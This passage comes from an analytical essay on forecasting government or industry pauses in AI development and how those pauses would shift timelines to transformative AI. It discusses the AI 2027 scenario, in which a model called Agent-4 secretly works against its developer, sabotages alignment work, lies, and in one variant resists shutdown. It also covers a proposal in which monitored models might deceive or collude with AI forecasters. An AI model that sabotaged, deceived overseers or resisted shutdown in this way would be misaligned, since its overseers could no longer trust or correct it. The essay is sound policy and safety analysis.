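| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Happened, then revoked |
| Limits on computing capacity by 2027 | 15% | None, with less than a month left |
| Enforced firmware updates that track how chips are used, by 2028 | 7% | Not yet due |
| Joint statement by three of the largest labs committing to constrain development or deployment, before 2027 | 50% | Arguably happened in May 2024 |
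| Both main candidates discuss AI meaningfully in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | Did not happen |
| An open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Happened in 2024 |

The reporting requirement came within six months. In an executive order on 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations and their safety test results. The requirement took effect in early 2024. That September, the department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

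How good the forecast was depends on what "by 2026" means. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. If the rule only had to exist at some point before 2026, the 15% forecast scores (1 − 0.15)² = 0.72, much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast always gets. If the rule had to be in force when 2026 began, the forecast scores 0.15² = 0.02, close to a perfect score of 0.

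Nothing since then has restored the federal requirement, and the access scheme in the June 2026 executive order is voluntary, as GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes. The European Union has required developers to notify it of their largest models since August 2025, but the workshop focused on American policy. A duty to report a training run does not slow it down, so for forecasting delay it is more useful to know how easily one president can undo another's order.

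The forecast about computing limits will almost certainly resolve to no. American export controls restrict the chips that some other countries can buy, but they began in 2022, so the workshop must have meant something else. A single no is weak evidence about whether 15% was an accurate forecast, since no would also be the expected result if the true probability were 5% or 30%.

No American rule appears to require chip firmware that tracks how the chips are used. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are, a smaller step than monitoring what the chips do. The 7% estimate still looks reasonable, perhaps slightly high.

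Whether the forecast of a joint statement came true again depends on the wording. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. A judge could reasonably count this as a yes, because it commits the companies to constraint on paper. But no actual slowdown followed, so the result would have disappointed anyone who read the 50% as the chance of one.

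The workshop's best-known conclusion was about warning shots. Participants gave a 30% chance of limits on computing by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, compared with 10% otherwise. Nobody can properly score the 30%, because no clear catastrophe happened before the deadline. The definition was surprisingly mild, since any disaster would count if it led a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly.

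These answers do not fit together well, either. Participants gave an 80% chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030. At a constant hazard rate, that implies about a one-in-three chance before 2025. The overall chance of computing limits by 2025 would then be 0.33 × 30% + 0.67 × 10%, or about 17%, yet the workshop gave only 15% by 2027. A hazard rate that rises over time could remove the contradiction. The mismatch could also come from taking medians across small groups that varied by question, so anyone who builds a chain from published medians should check that they are consistent.

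### Fast progress and slow politics

Todd's scoring in October 2026 shows how inaccurate forecasts about AI itself can be. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. This was more optimistic than most, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one in September 2026.

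Scores on social questions give little support to the idea that forecasters who expected too little from AI also expected too little from politicians reacting to it. Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. They predicted AI's test scores fairly well. They underestimated annualized revenue for three leading companies, expecting $16 billion when the true figure was $30.4 billion. But they overestimated public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, and it reached only about 0.6%. A few who predicted more than 5% had expected job losses and worries about safety to cause a spike in public attention.

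A crowd on another platform also seems to have expected political action too early. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* asked whether the United States would introduce new or expanded export controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights in 2025. The consensus was 55% in May and 10% three weeks before the end of the year. Most of this fall reflects the passing of time, since at a constant hazard rate the 55% would have dropped to about 7% by then if nothing had happened. The government did restrict foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, less than six months after the deadline, so the crowd may have been wrong only about the date. On an easier question, the initiative's consensus was a 1% chance that a federal law would substantively regulate AI before 2026, and none did.

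Political reactions tend to lag behind AI progress because voters have to notice an effect on their own lives and legislators have to agree on a response, whereas a test score changes on the day a company releases a better model. Todd observes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far. A forecaster who predicted political reaction from test scores alone would have overestimated it in 2025.

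A pause question's deadline also affects whether surprisingly fast progress should raise or lower the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a government-ordered slowdown by the end of 2028 a 25% chance if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. Raising the chance of fast progress from 30% to 80% then raises the overall chance from 14.5% to 22%. But if the question is whether the government will delay TED-AI, faster progress also brings the deadline closer. The Swift forecasters with the shortest timelines tended to give lower probabilities on that question. A forecaster who moves their TED-AI date earlier to correct for Todd's findings might therefore have to lower the chance of a mandated delay, even if they expect politicians to be more alarmed.

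### Markets with too few traders

Prediction markets would be a good way to check panels' forecasts if enough people traded on pauses. Kalshi's contract had attracted only about $5,000 when its price was 10%, so one person with modest savings could probably have moved the price. Related questions have attracted little interest too. Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) covers the American lead on several AI benchmarks, which would help to estimate how long an American pause could last. It had 11 forecasters in an early snapshot.

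Low-probability contracts also tend to stay overpriced. Suppose the true chance of a pause within two years is 4%, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 10 cents. A trader who knows this can bet against the pause by paying 90 cents for an expected payout of 96 cents. The expected return is about 6.7% over two years, less than a safe bond paying 4% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest on the money, the trader has no reason to correct the price. A small, distant contract can therefore trade at 10 cents even if informed traders think the probability is much lower than 10%.

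Heavily traded markets are hard to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed ForecastBench, which compares AI and human forecasters and gives them the market price for some questions. Of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August, none reliably did better than the price they received, and 442 did worse. This is a good reason to trust the price of a contract on a presidential election, but not the price of a contract few people have traded.

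Conditional markets, in which a bet stands only if some event happens, would be even more useful, because most questions about a pause are conditional, such as how likely China is to stop if the United States does. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that prediction markets have been slow to try them, partly because they have to refund everyone when the condition fails and partly because sports betting attracts more customers. Refunds would be a particular problem for a pause, because if a market depended on a three-week halt with a 5% chance of happening, there would be a 95% chance that traders locked up their money and only got their stakes back.

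### AI forecasters

AI systems could fill some of these gaps, because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply and without anyone betting against them. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The strongest are specialized systems from companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, and general models are about six months behind.

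In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap was closing or closed on the institute's own test. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with a group of humans who answered once, in 2024. An earlier Good Judgment post, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), quotes forecasters who thought the test favoured AI because many questions were about weather, sports and financial data. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but the objection about subject matter is relevant to a pause, because a forecast of what Trump and Xi will agree to depends on judgement about a few people, with very little data.

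Scores from old questions need particular caution. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, warns against trusting claims based on asking models about past events, because information about the answer can leak into the test. This would be a serious problem for anyone who later tested AI forecasters on the pauses of 2026, since a newer model's training data may include accounts of them.

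Researchers have already begun using these systems to forecast politics. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and gives the AI systems' reasons. Someone could cheaply collect similar forecasts about a pause. The AI forecasts should come from systems built on different models, though, because eight systems built on one model could agree closely and all make the same mistake.

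Conditional questions are the main gap in the evidence. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition was. The researchers he spoke to thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected it to improve gradually. A new test should give a better measure within months.

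Questions about causes are harder still, because a conditional forecast also includes the effects of whatever made the pause happen. An AI system could try to separate those effects from the pause's own by forecasting many combinations of circumstances, such as a pause with and without a recent accident, and comparing cases that differ only in the pause. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but feasible for a machine. Nobody has shown how well this works. The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and watch what happens.

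AI forecasters, like human ones, tend to underestimate AI progress. Earlier in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. An AI system's forecast of a pause could therefore reflect a good understanding of Congress but put TED-AI much too late.

### Forecasts that would trigger a pause

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes using forecasts to trigger pauses in AI development. A government agency, or an outside body working for it, would run a set of AI forecasters with read-only access to every frontier lab's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the chance of specific disasters 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead if the lab's current plans continued. If the chance passed a set limit, the lab would have to pause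 frontier development. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period.

Such a forecast would have to be precise. Abaluck's example is the chance that, if OpenAI releases GPT-7 to developers by June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards, the model will be a substantial cause of an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029. With a forecast like this, a pause could begin before anyone had built the dangerous model, rather than waiting for a model to fail a safety test. Abaluck leaves the level of risk that would trigger a pause for later work, but says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action.

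A lab that expected to cross the limit might become more careful, which is what Abaluck intends. It might also hide information, so he proposes heavy penalties for concealment, including criminal liability. The models under examination could try to deceive the forecasters or collude with them. To make this harder, the agency would use forecasting models from several developers and not tell the labs which ones. The forecasters would run on secure computers and release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

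If forecasters estimate the risk "if current plans continue", a high forecast won't look wrong when it causes a pause that prevents the disaster. But that forecast can't be scored, because the plans did not continue. Only forecasts too low to cause a pause can be checked against what happens. Abaluck would partly get around this by first checking the AI systems on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents, and by using human superforecasters until the AI systems matched them. A system that predicts release dates very well could still be poor at predicting pandemics.

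If a government adopted the proposal, forecasting a pause would partly mean predicting what later forecasts will be. If a well-calibrated system gives an event a 0.5% chance, probability theory implies at most a one-in-ten chance that its forecast for the same event will ever reach 5%. McCaslin and colleagues use the same rule to show that someone who gives an outcome a one-in-a-million chance has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever raising it to 0.1%. The rule holds for an event with a fixed deadline, but Abaluck's forecasts look a fixed number of months ahead. Each new one covers a later period with more capable models, so the chance of eventually crossing the limit could be much higher.

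## Writing scenarios in which AI is slowed

The Swift Centre's forecasters could give a 19% chance of a year's delay without agreeing on how it would come about, but scenario writers have to commit to one sequence of events and work out who makes each decision and what those people know at the time. In *AI 2027*, for example, American officials spend August 2027 planning for an AI that goes rogue and considering an arms-control treaty, but the public does not hear about the most dangerous model until October. A forecaster who estimated only the chance of public pressure could easily overlook that voters can't react to a model before they know it exists.

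Only a predictive scenario directly reflects what its authors think is likely. A recommended scenario describes what its authors think people should do. Other writers start with a list of drivers, the factors that could push events one way or another, and use it to produce a set of contrasting futures so that planners can test a policy against all of them.

### The branch point in *AI 2027*

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. By September 2027, OpenBrain has built Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. The company's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against it. One sign is that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been sabotaging the work. The team writes a memo, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the New York Times.

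A public backlash follows. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, with support from India, Israel, Russia and China. The White House was already worried about the speed of progress and OpenBrain's power, so it sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The safety team asks the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

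AI 2027 has two endings, which diverge at a committee vote. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, two members vote differently, and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down. Neither Congress nor the voters decide, so public anger matters only if it sways committee members.

OpenBrain first cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, then brings in outside researchers, who catch it lying. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so even the "slowdown" is extremely fast by today's standards. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to shut down the most advanced projects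 of five American rivals. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%.

By February 2028, a successor called Safer-3 beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, which is close to the definition of TED-AI. In the race ending, AI passes that level in November or December 2027. The story's most dramatic political intervention therefore delays TED-AI by only two or three months. On the Swift panel's questions, it would count as a delay of at least one month but less than six.

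Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time with no particular ending in mind, then threw it away and started again. After finishing the race ending, they added the slowdown to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Having two endings is therefore no evidence that they are equally likely. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, MIRI researcher Max Harms considers the race ending the only realistic one. He writes that the slowdown contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles", though he grants that Kokotajlo and colleagues did not mean it to be realistic.

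About 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs, also informed the scenario. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, most runs end with superintelligence. This is weak evidence against a slowdown, because each game starts in the story's April 2027 and so cannot include a pause that began earlier. By that point in the story, an American company has a superhuman AI programmer and China has stolen a copy.

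### A slowdown as advice: *AI 2040: Plan A*

In both endings, the United States and China fail to agree on a pause in 2027. The president sees no reason to stop when the United States is ahead, and neither country trusts the other to keep a deal when they are level. In July 2026, the same group published a scenario in which the two countries do agree to pause.

The AI Futures Project had not become more optimistic about diplomacy when it published *AI 2040*. The announcement calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it adds that the plan is plausible enough to aim for. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen. The plan's publication therefore gives forecasters no reason to raise their estimate of the chance of a treaty.

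The main steps, as SmarterX, an AI education company, and Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describe them, are:

1. In 2027, Congress passes an AI transparency law that changes little.
2. AI becomes the biggest issue of the 2028 presidential election, and candidates argue over rival plans. Plan A is a verified slowdown through international cooperation, Plan B is a contest with China led by an American coalition, and Plan C uses up the American lead.
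3. The United States and China set up a joint system for regulating AI.
4. Chip makers sell only to licensed customers, and auditors check what the chips are doing. Officials can trace about 98.5% of the chips that already exist.
5. Companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

If the world had 20 million advanced chips, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000, enough for a serious secret project unless inspectors found it. Gan's model of cheating suggests that this danger would grow the longer the agreement lasted.

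Plan A slows the most dangerous research. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, write that the plan bans runaway intelligence explosions and spends a decade working cautiously on alignment, while the economy still grows extraordinarily fast.

The scenario's politics are its weakest part. One reader, commenting on the announcement, objected that the scenario assumes political leaders will see AI as the AI safety community does by 2028, including how it affects relations with China. The reader also asked why a government that feared the AI companies would not take them over, which is a good question, especially since the president in *AI 2027* does something close to that.

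Timing is another problem. A president elected in November 2028 takes office in January 2029, which leaves a year or two before superintelligence would otherwise arrive in the story. But the group's November 2026 update put the intelligence explosion in 2027. If the update is right, the election comes too late, and the current administration would have to make the deal.

### Contrasting futures from a list of drivers

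The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used a more systematic method. Its researchers listed 25 parameters that could change important decisions about AI and cut them to nine. They wanted the parameters to be as independent as possible, and neither remote causes nor mere consequences of the others. They turned each of the nine into a statement that could be true or false, such as that one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

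Nine yes-or-no statements have 512 possible combinations. The researchers discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five finished scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in how fast AI advances and how many developers control it.

The researchers ruled out an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI could make AI research at least three times faster. This single judgement eliminates 128 of the 512 combinations. It is debatable, because governments might start racing towards a technology they expect but don't yet have.

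The choice of drivers matters even more for a pause, because only one of the nine describes a deliberate slowdown. That driver is a binding agreement among at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, to restrict models above some threshold. A deal between just those two countries would not count, nor would an American law or a company's own pause.

Two of the rejected parameters would be useful to a forecaster looking for early signs of a pause. One was a leading company crossing a danger threshold in its own safety policy without the promised safeguards, which should in theory force it to pause. The other was more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. The researchers dropped both because they mainly affect other things, such as the chance of a treaty. That makes sense when the goal is to choose a few distinct futures.

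This method does not produce probabilities. If three of ten scenario types included a treaty, that would not mean a treaty had a 30% chance, because the types are not equally likely. The researchers describe their scenarios as "not predictive" and acknowledge that people will disagree about which are plausible.

In their April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of advanced AI to structure scenarios. Military planners similarly prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would have serious consequences. They also recommend that governments decide in advance what would make them revise their plans, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

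The review's list of gaps is long. Few forecasts of advanced AI have reached their deadlines, so researchers can't yet tell whose probabilities to trust. Tests of AI ability become outdated quickly, and influential models have had little independent scrutiny. The review calls for outsiders to challenge these models' assumptions and compare their predictions with events. (Language models drafted most of the review itself, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

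Planning without probabilities works well for precautions that take little effort, such as writing an emergency plan, but less well for deciding how far to move a forecast date for TED-AI, because the forecaster has to assign the slowdown a probability. Both of the review's example triggers are technical, so forecasters interested in a pause would need to add political ones.

### Why a detailed story seems too likely

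People tend to judge a story more likely when details make it easier to imagine. This can lead to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two events together are more probable than one of them alone. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average answer was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

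The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has at least eight important steps. If each of eight steps had an 80% chance, given that all the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all eight happening would be about 17%.

| Step | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| An American company builds an AI better than human AI researchers | 80% |
| Its safety team finds signs that the AI is working against it | 64% |
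| Someone leaks the findings | 51% |
| The public and Congress react strongly | 41% |
| The government gains a say in running the company | 33% |
| The people in charge vote to slow down | 26% |
| Researchers confirm the problem and shut the AI down | 21% |
| They build a safer replacement in time | 17% |

Each step seems likely at 80%, but the chance that all of them happen is only 17%, and 80% is generous for some steps. If the vote is a coin toss, as the two 6–4 results might suggest, the overall chance falls to about 10%.

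The opposite mistake is to treat 17% as the chance of a slowdown. In this example the slowdown begins at the sixth step, and the chance of reaching it by this route alone is 26%. A slowdown could also happen without a leak, for instance if government testers found the problem first. If it had a 10% chance in the 49% of cases where the story fails by the third step, that would add about five percentage points to the 26%.

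Some details in a scenario, such as which newspaper receives a memo, make the exact story less likely but don't affect the forecast. Before making an estimate, a forecaster should remove these details and keep the ones that would change the outcome if they were different.

### Turning a scenario into questions

Forecasters can find the important details in a scenario by changing an assumption and writing the story again. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* puts two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain, where the original scenario had them three to nine months behind. It also has Agent-4 resist being shut down. With rivals that close, a vote by one company's committee could slow the frontier for only about a month. The reliance on a single committee is therefore worth testing, which forecasters can do by tracking the gaps between the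 leading American companies.

Scenarios also contain steps that people can check years before the ending. *AI 2027* includes a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, and 20% of Americans naming AI as the country's most important problem by October 2027. The second makes a better forecasting question because Gallup already runs the poll. A question about the protest would need to specify who counts the crowd and whether to include people protesting about data centres.

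Early steps are the most useful to ask about, even if they are less dramatic. Someone who waits for the committee's vote will learn about the slowdown only when it starts. A forecaster could ask much sooner whether companies must report signs of misalignment to the government, since without that requirement officials would need a whistleblower to find out about them.

### How *AI 2027* has done on technology and politics

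In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, though they published the figures behind their grades.

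The 2025 part of the scenario contains almost no politics, so those grades are weak evidence of how well the group predicts governments. The table compares some of the scenario's later political events, many of which were not due until 2027, with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Event in *AI 2027* | Date in the story | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China starts merging its AI research into one national effort | Early 2026 | No visible merger; companies such as Moonshot AI still released their own models |
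| The Pentagon quietly contracts with the leading AI company | Late 2026 | It publicly awarded OpenAI a contract in June 2025 |
| The United States rebuffs Chinese interest in arms control | August 2027 | Trump opposed global AI rules, but the countries set up a dialogue and an incident channel |
| Congress investigates a misbehaving AI | October 2027 | Senators demanded information and held a hearing in September 2026 |
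| The government gains a say in running the leading company | October 2027 | It controlled some releases from June 2026 but had no seat in management |
| 20% of Americans name AI as the top problem | October 2027 | About 0.6% named computers or technology at the end of 2025 |

The US government reacted to AI about a year earlier than in the story, but more mildly. This comparison is based on selected events. A fair grading would list every political prediction before checking any of them.

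The scenario's largest error so far may be how it portrays the companies. In the scenario, OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise that lets work continue at almost full speed. In reality, Nolan (2026) reported in July, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that employees were openly asking the government to help build a slowdown plan. The scenario also contains nothing like the endorsements of 12 September, when the four biggest AI labs backed a slower pace within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

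The group also thought major government intervention was unlikely before anyone built an automated research engineer. The export controls that took two Anthropic models offline for 19 days, starting in June 2026, arguably contradict this. It depends on whether that interruption counts as major and how much of a research engineer's job AI could already do.

If the alarm came earlier, a halt would give up less progress and be easier for a company to accept. In the story, the alarm comes when AI is making research about 50 times faster, so a one-month halt gives up roughly four years of ordinary progress. A halt in late 2026 would have given up far less. But the evidence of danger would also be less frightening than a leaked memo about Agent-4, so the public pressure that moved the fictional committee may be missing.

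## Adding a pause to a forecast of AI progress

A forecast of a pause is little help in predicting when TED-AI will arrive until someone combines it with a forecast of AI progress. The simplest method is to take the date on which TED-AI would arrive without pacing (T) and add the delay that deliberate pacing would cause (D). Both are uncertain, so a computer draws a T at random from the no-pacing forecast and a D at random from a panel's answers, adds them, and repeats this thousands of times. The distribution of the results is the all-things-considered forecast.

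### A small example by hand

Suppose that, without pacing, TED-AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 48 months, so its median arrival is month 24. Suppose also that pacing has a 30% chance of causing no delay, a 50% chance of a 4-month delay and a 20% chance of a 30-month delay. The median delay is then 4 months and the mean is 8 months, the same as the figures Oscar derived from the Swift panel.

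For TED-AI to arrive by month x after a 4-month delay, it must originally have been due by month x − 4. For any x between 30 and 48, therefore:

P(arrival by month x) = 0.3 × x/48 + 0.5 × (x − 4)/48 + 0.2 × (x − 30)/48 = (x − 8)/48

This reaches 50% at month 32, so the median moves by 8 months.

| TED-AI arrives within | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 25% | 16% |
| 24 months | 50% | 36% |
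| 36 months | 75% | 58% |
| 48 months | 100% | 83% |

With a flat distribution like this one, the median date moves by exactly the mean delay. If T were known exactly, it would move by the median delay, 4 months. But when T could fall anywhere in a period of several years, a 30-month delay moves even some of the earliest dates past the old median, so the rare long delays have much more effect. If TED-AI instead had a constant hazard rate and the same 24-month median, the median would move by about 10 months, because fewer arrivals fall in each later month and it takes longer to make up the lost probability.

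This is why delays with a median of 4 months can move the AI Futures Project's median dates for TED-AI by 7 to 9 months. Oscar did the calculation separately for each of the project's forecasters. He took each forecaster's August distribution, shifted it to match their November median and chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027, and added the Swift delays. The rest of each distribution's shape therefore comes from August. The project has not endorsed the results.

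Oscar also gives an example of how the adjustment could affect someone's choice of work. If pacing raises the chance that TED-AI has not arrived by the end of 2028 from about 20% to 40%, work that becomes useful only after that date is about twice as valuable.

### The November forecasts

The dates Oscar adjusted had just become much earlier. In their November update, which assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. They all thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. A company has a SAR roughly when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

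In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave the three forecasters' median dates for an easier milestone as November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. That milestone is an AI so useful for coding that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it.

The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised the investigators. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*.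 Less than three months earlier, the estimated chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

They then used several methods to forecast when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
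| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each gain in capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The February date seems the least reliable. It comes from the unusual runs of a model whose forecast had just proved badly wrong, and the group has not worked out why. The date moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. The other methods are simpler, and most leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring.

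*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR found no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further. But outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely confirmed METR's findings, then changed his mind about what they imply. He argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, the increase could speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any further help from AI.

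He also doubts the size of AI's contribution. In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. OpenAI researchers' answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, but they were comparing current models with the older GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already provided.

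For this calculation, Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR studied only AI research, and the data TED-AI needs from other fields may be slow to collect. Mowshowitz makes a smaller correction, putting the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. A forecaster who accepts either point should use later values of T. Governments would then have longer to act, so the forecaster may also need longer delays.

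### When the pause has to come first

A pause can delay TED-AI only if it starts before TED-AI arrives. A forecaster can estimate the chance of this by treating the two events as a race between constant hazard rates. If a pause arrives at rate *h* per year and TED-AI at rate *g*, the chance that neither has happened by time *t* is e^−(h+g)t. Multiplying this by *h* gives the rate at which a pause comes first at that moment, and adding up over all future moments gives:

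P(pause comes first) = h/(h + g)

With annual rates of 0.1 for a pause and 0.4 for TED-AI, the probability that the pause comes first is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The probability that it comes first and starts within three years is 0.2 × (1 − e^−1.5), or about 16%. A forecaster who ignored TED-AI would calculate 1 − e^−0.3, or about 26%, which wrongly includes pauses that would start after TED-AI arrives.

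The chance that the pause comes first depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If *g* doubles to 0.8, that chance falls to 11%. If alarm about faster progress also doubles *h*, it returns to 20%.

Constant rates describe legislation poorly, because a new Congress can't pass a law and start enforcing it the next day. Suppose that no pause can begin during the first year. At *g* = 0.4, there is a 67% chance that TED-AI has not arrived by then, so the chance that the pause comes first is 0.67 × 20%, or 13%. At *g* = 0.8, that chance is 5%. These two values of *g* give TED-AI a 33% and 55% chance, respectively, of arriving within a year, close to the range in the November update. To bring the 5% back up to 13%, alarm would have to raise the pause rate from 0.1 to about 0.34 a year.

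### Whether short timelines make a pause less likely

Oscar's calculation gives pacing the same chance of happening whether TED-AI is due in 2027 or 2040. He acknowledges that this is a simplification. Longer timelines give governments more time to understand the situation and pass strong laws, but shorter ones make the situation more frightening and pacing more urgent. He expects the first effect to be stronger.

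The panel's answers about pacing ordered by the US government are consistent with this, since the forecasters with the shortest timelines tended to think such pacing less likely. But this compares only eight people, who may also disagree about politics. A better test would give every forecaster the same two dates for TED-AI and ask how long a delay they expect under each. Voluntary pacing might follow a different pattern, because an alarmed company can stop a training run within days.

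The example with 48 months shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the average delay is still 8 months, but the chances of each delay depend on when TED-AI was due. If it was due in the first two years, there is a 50% chance of no delay and a 5% chance of a 30-month delay. If it was due later, those chances are 10% and 35%. The median then moves by about 5 months instead of 8, and the chance of TED-AI within two years is 44% instead of 36%. If alarm is the stronger effect and the two sets of chances are swapped, the median moves by about 9.5 months and the chance within two years falls to 28%.

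If Oscar is right about which effect is stronger, his adjustment probably moves the median too far and makes very early dates look too unlikely. He combined the Swift delays with the AI Futures Project's dates, which could add to the problem. Each panelist presumably had their own date for TED-AI in mind when estimating the delay. If those dates were later than the AI Futures Project's, the panelists were imagining governments with more time.

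### Why a year's halt may not cause a year's delay

The length of a proposed pause is usually too large a value for D, because some work continues during a pause.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Multiplied together, these increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by a factor of 11.25 a year.

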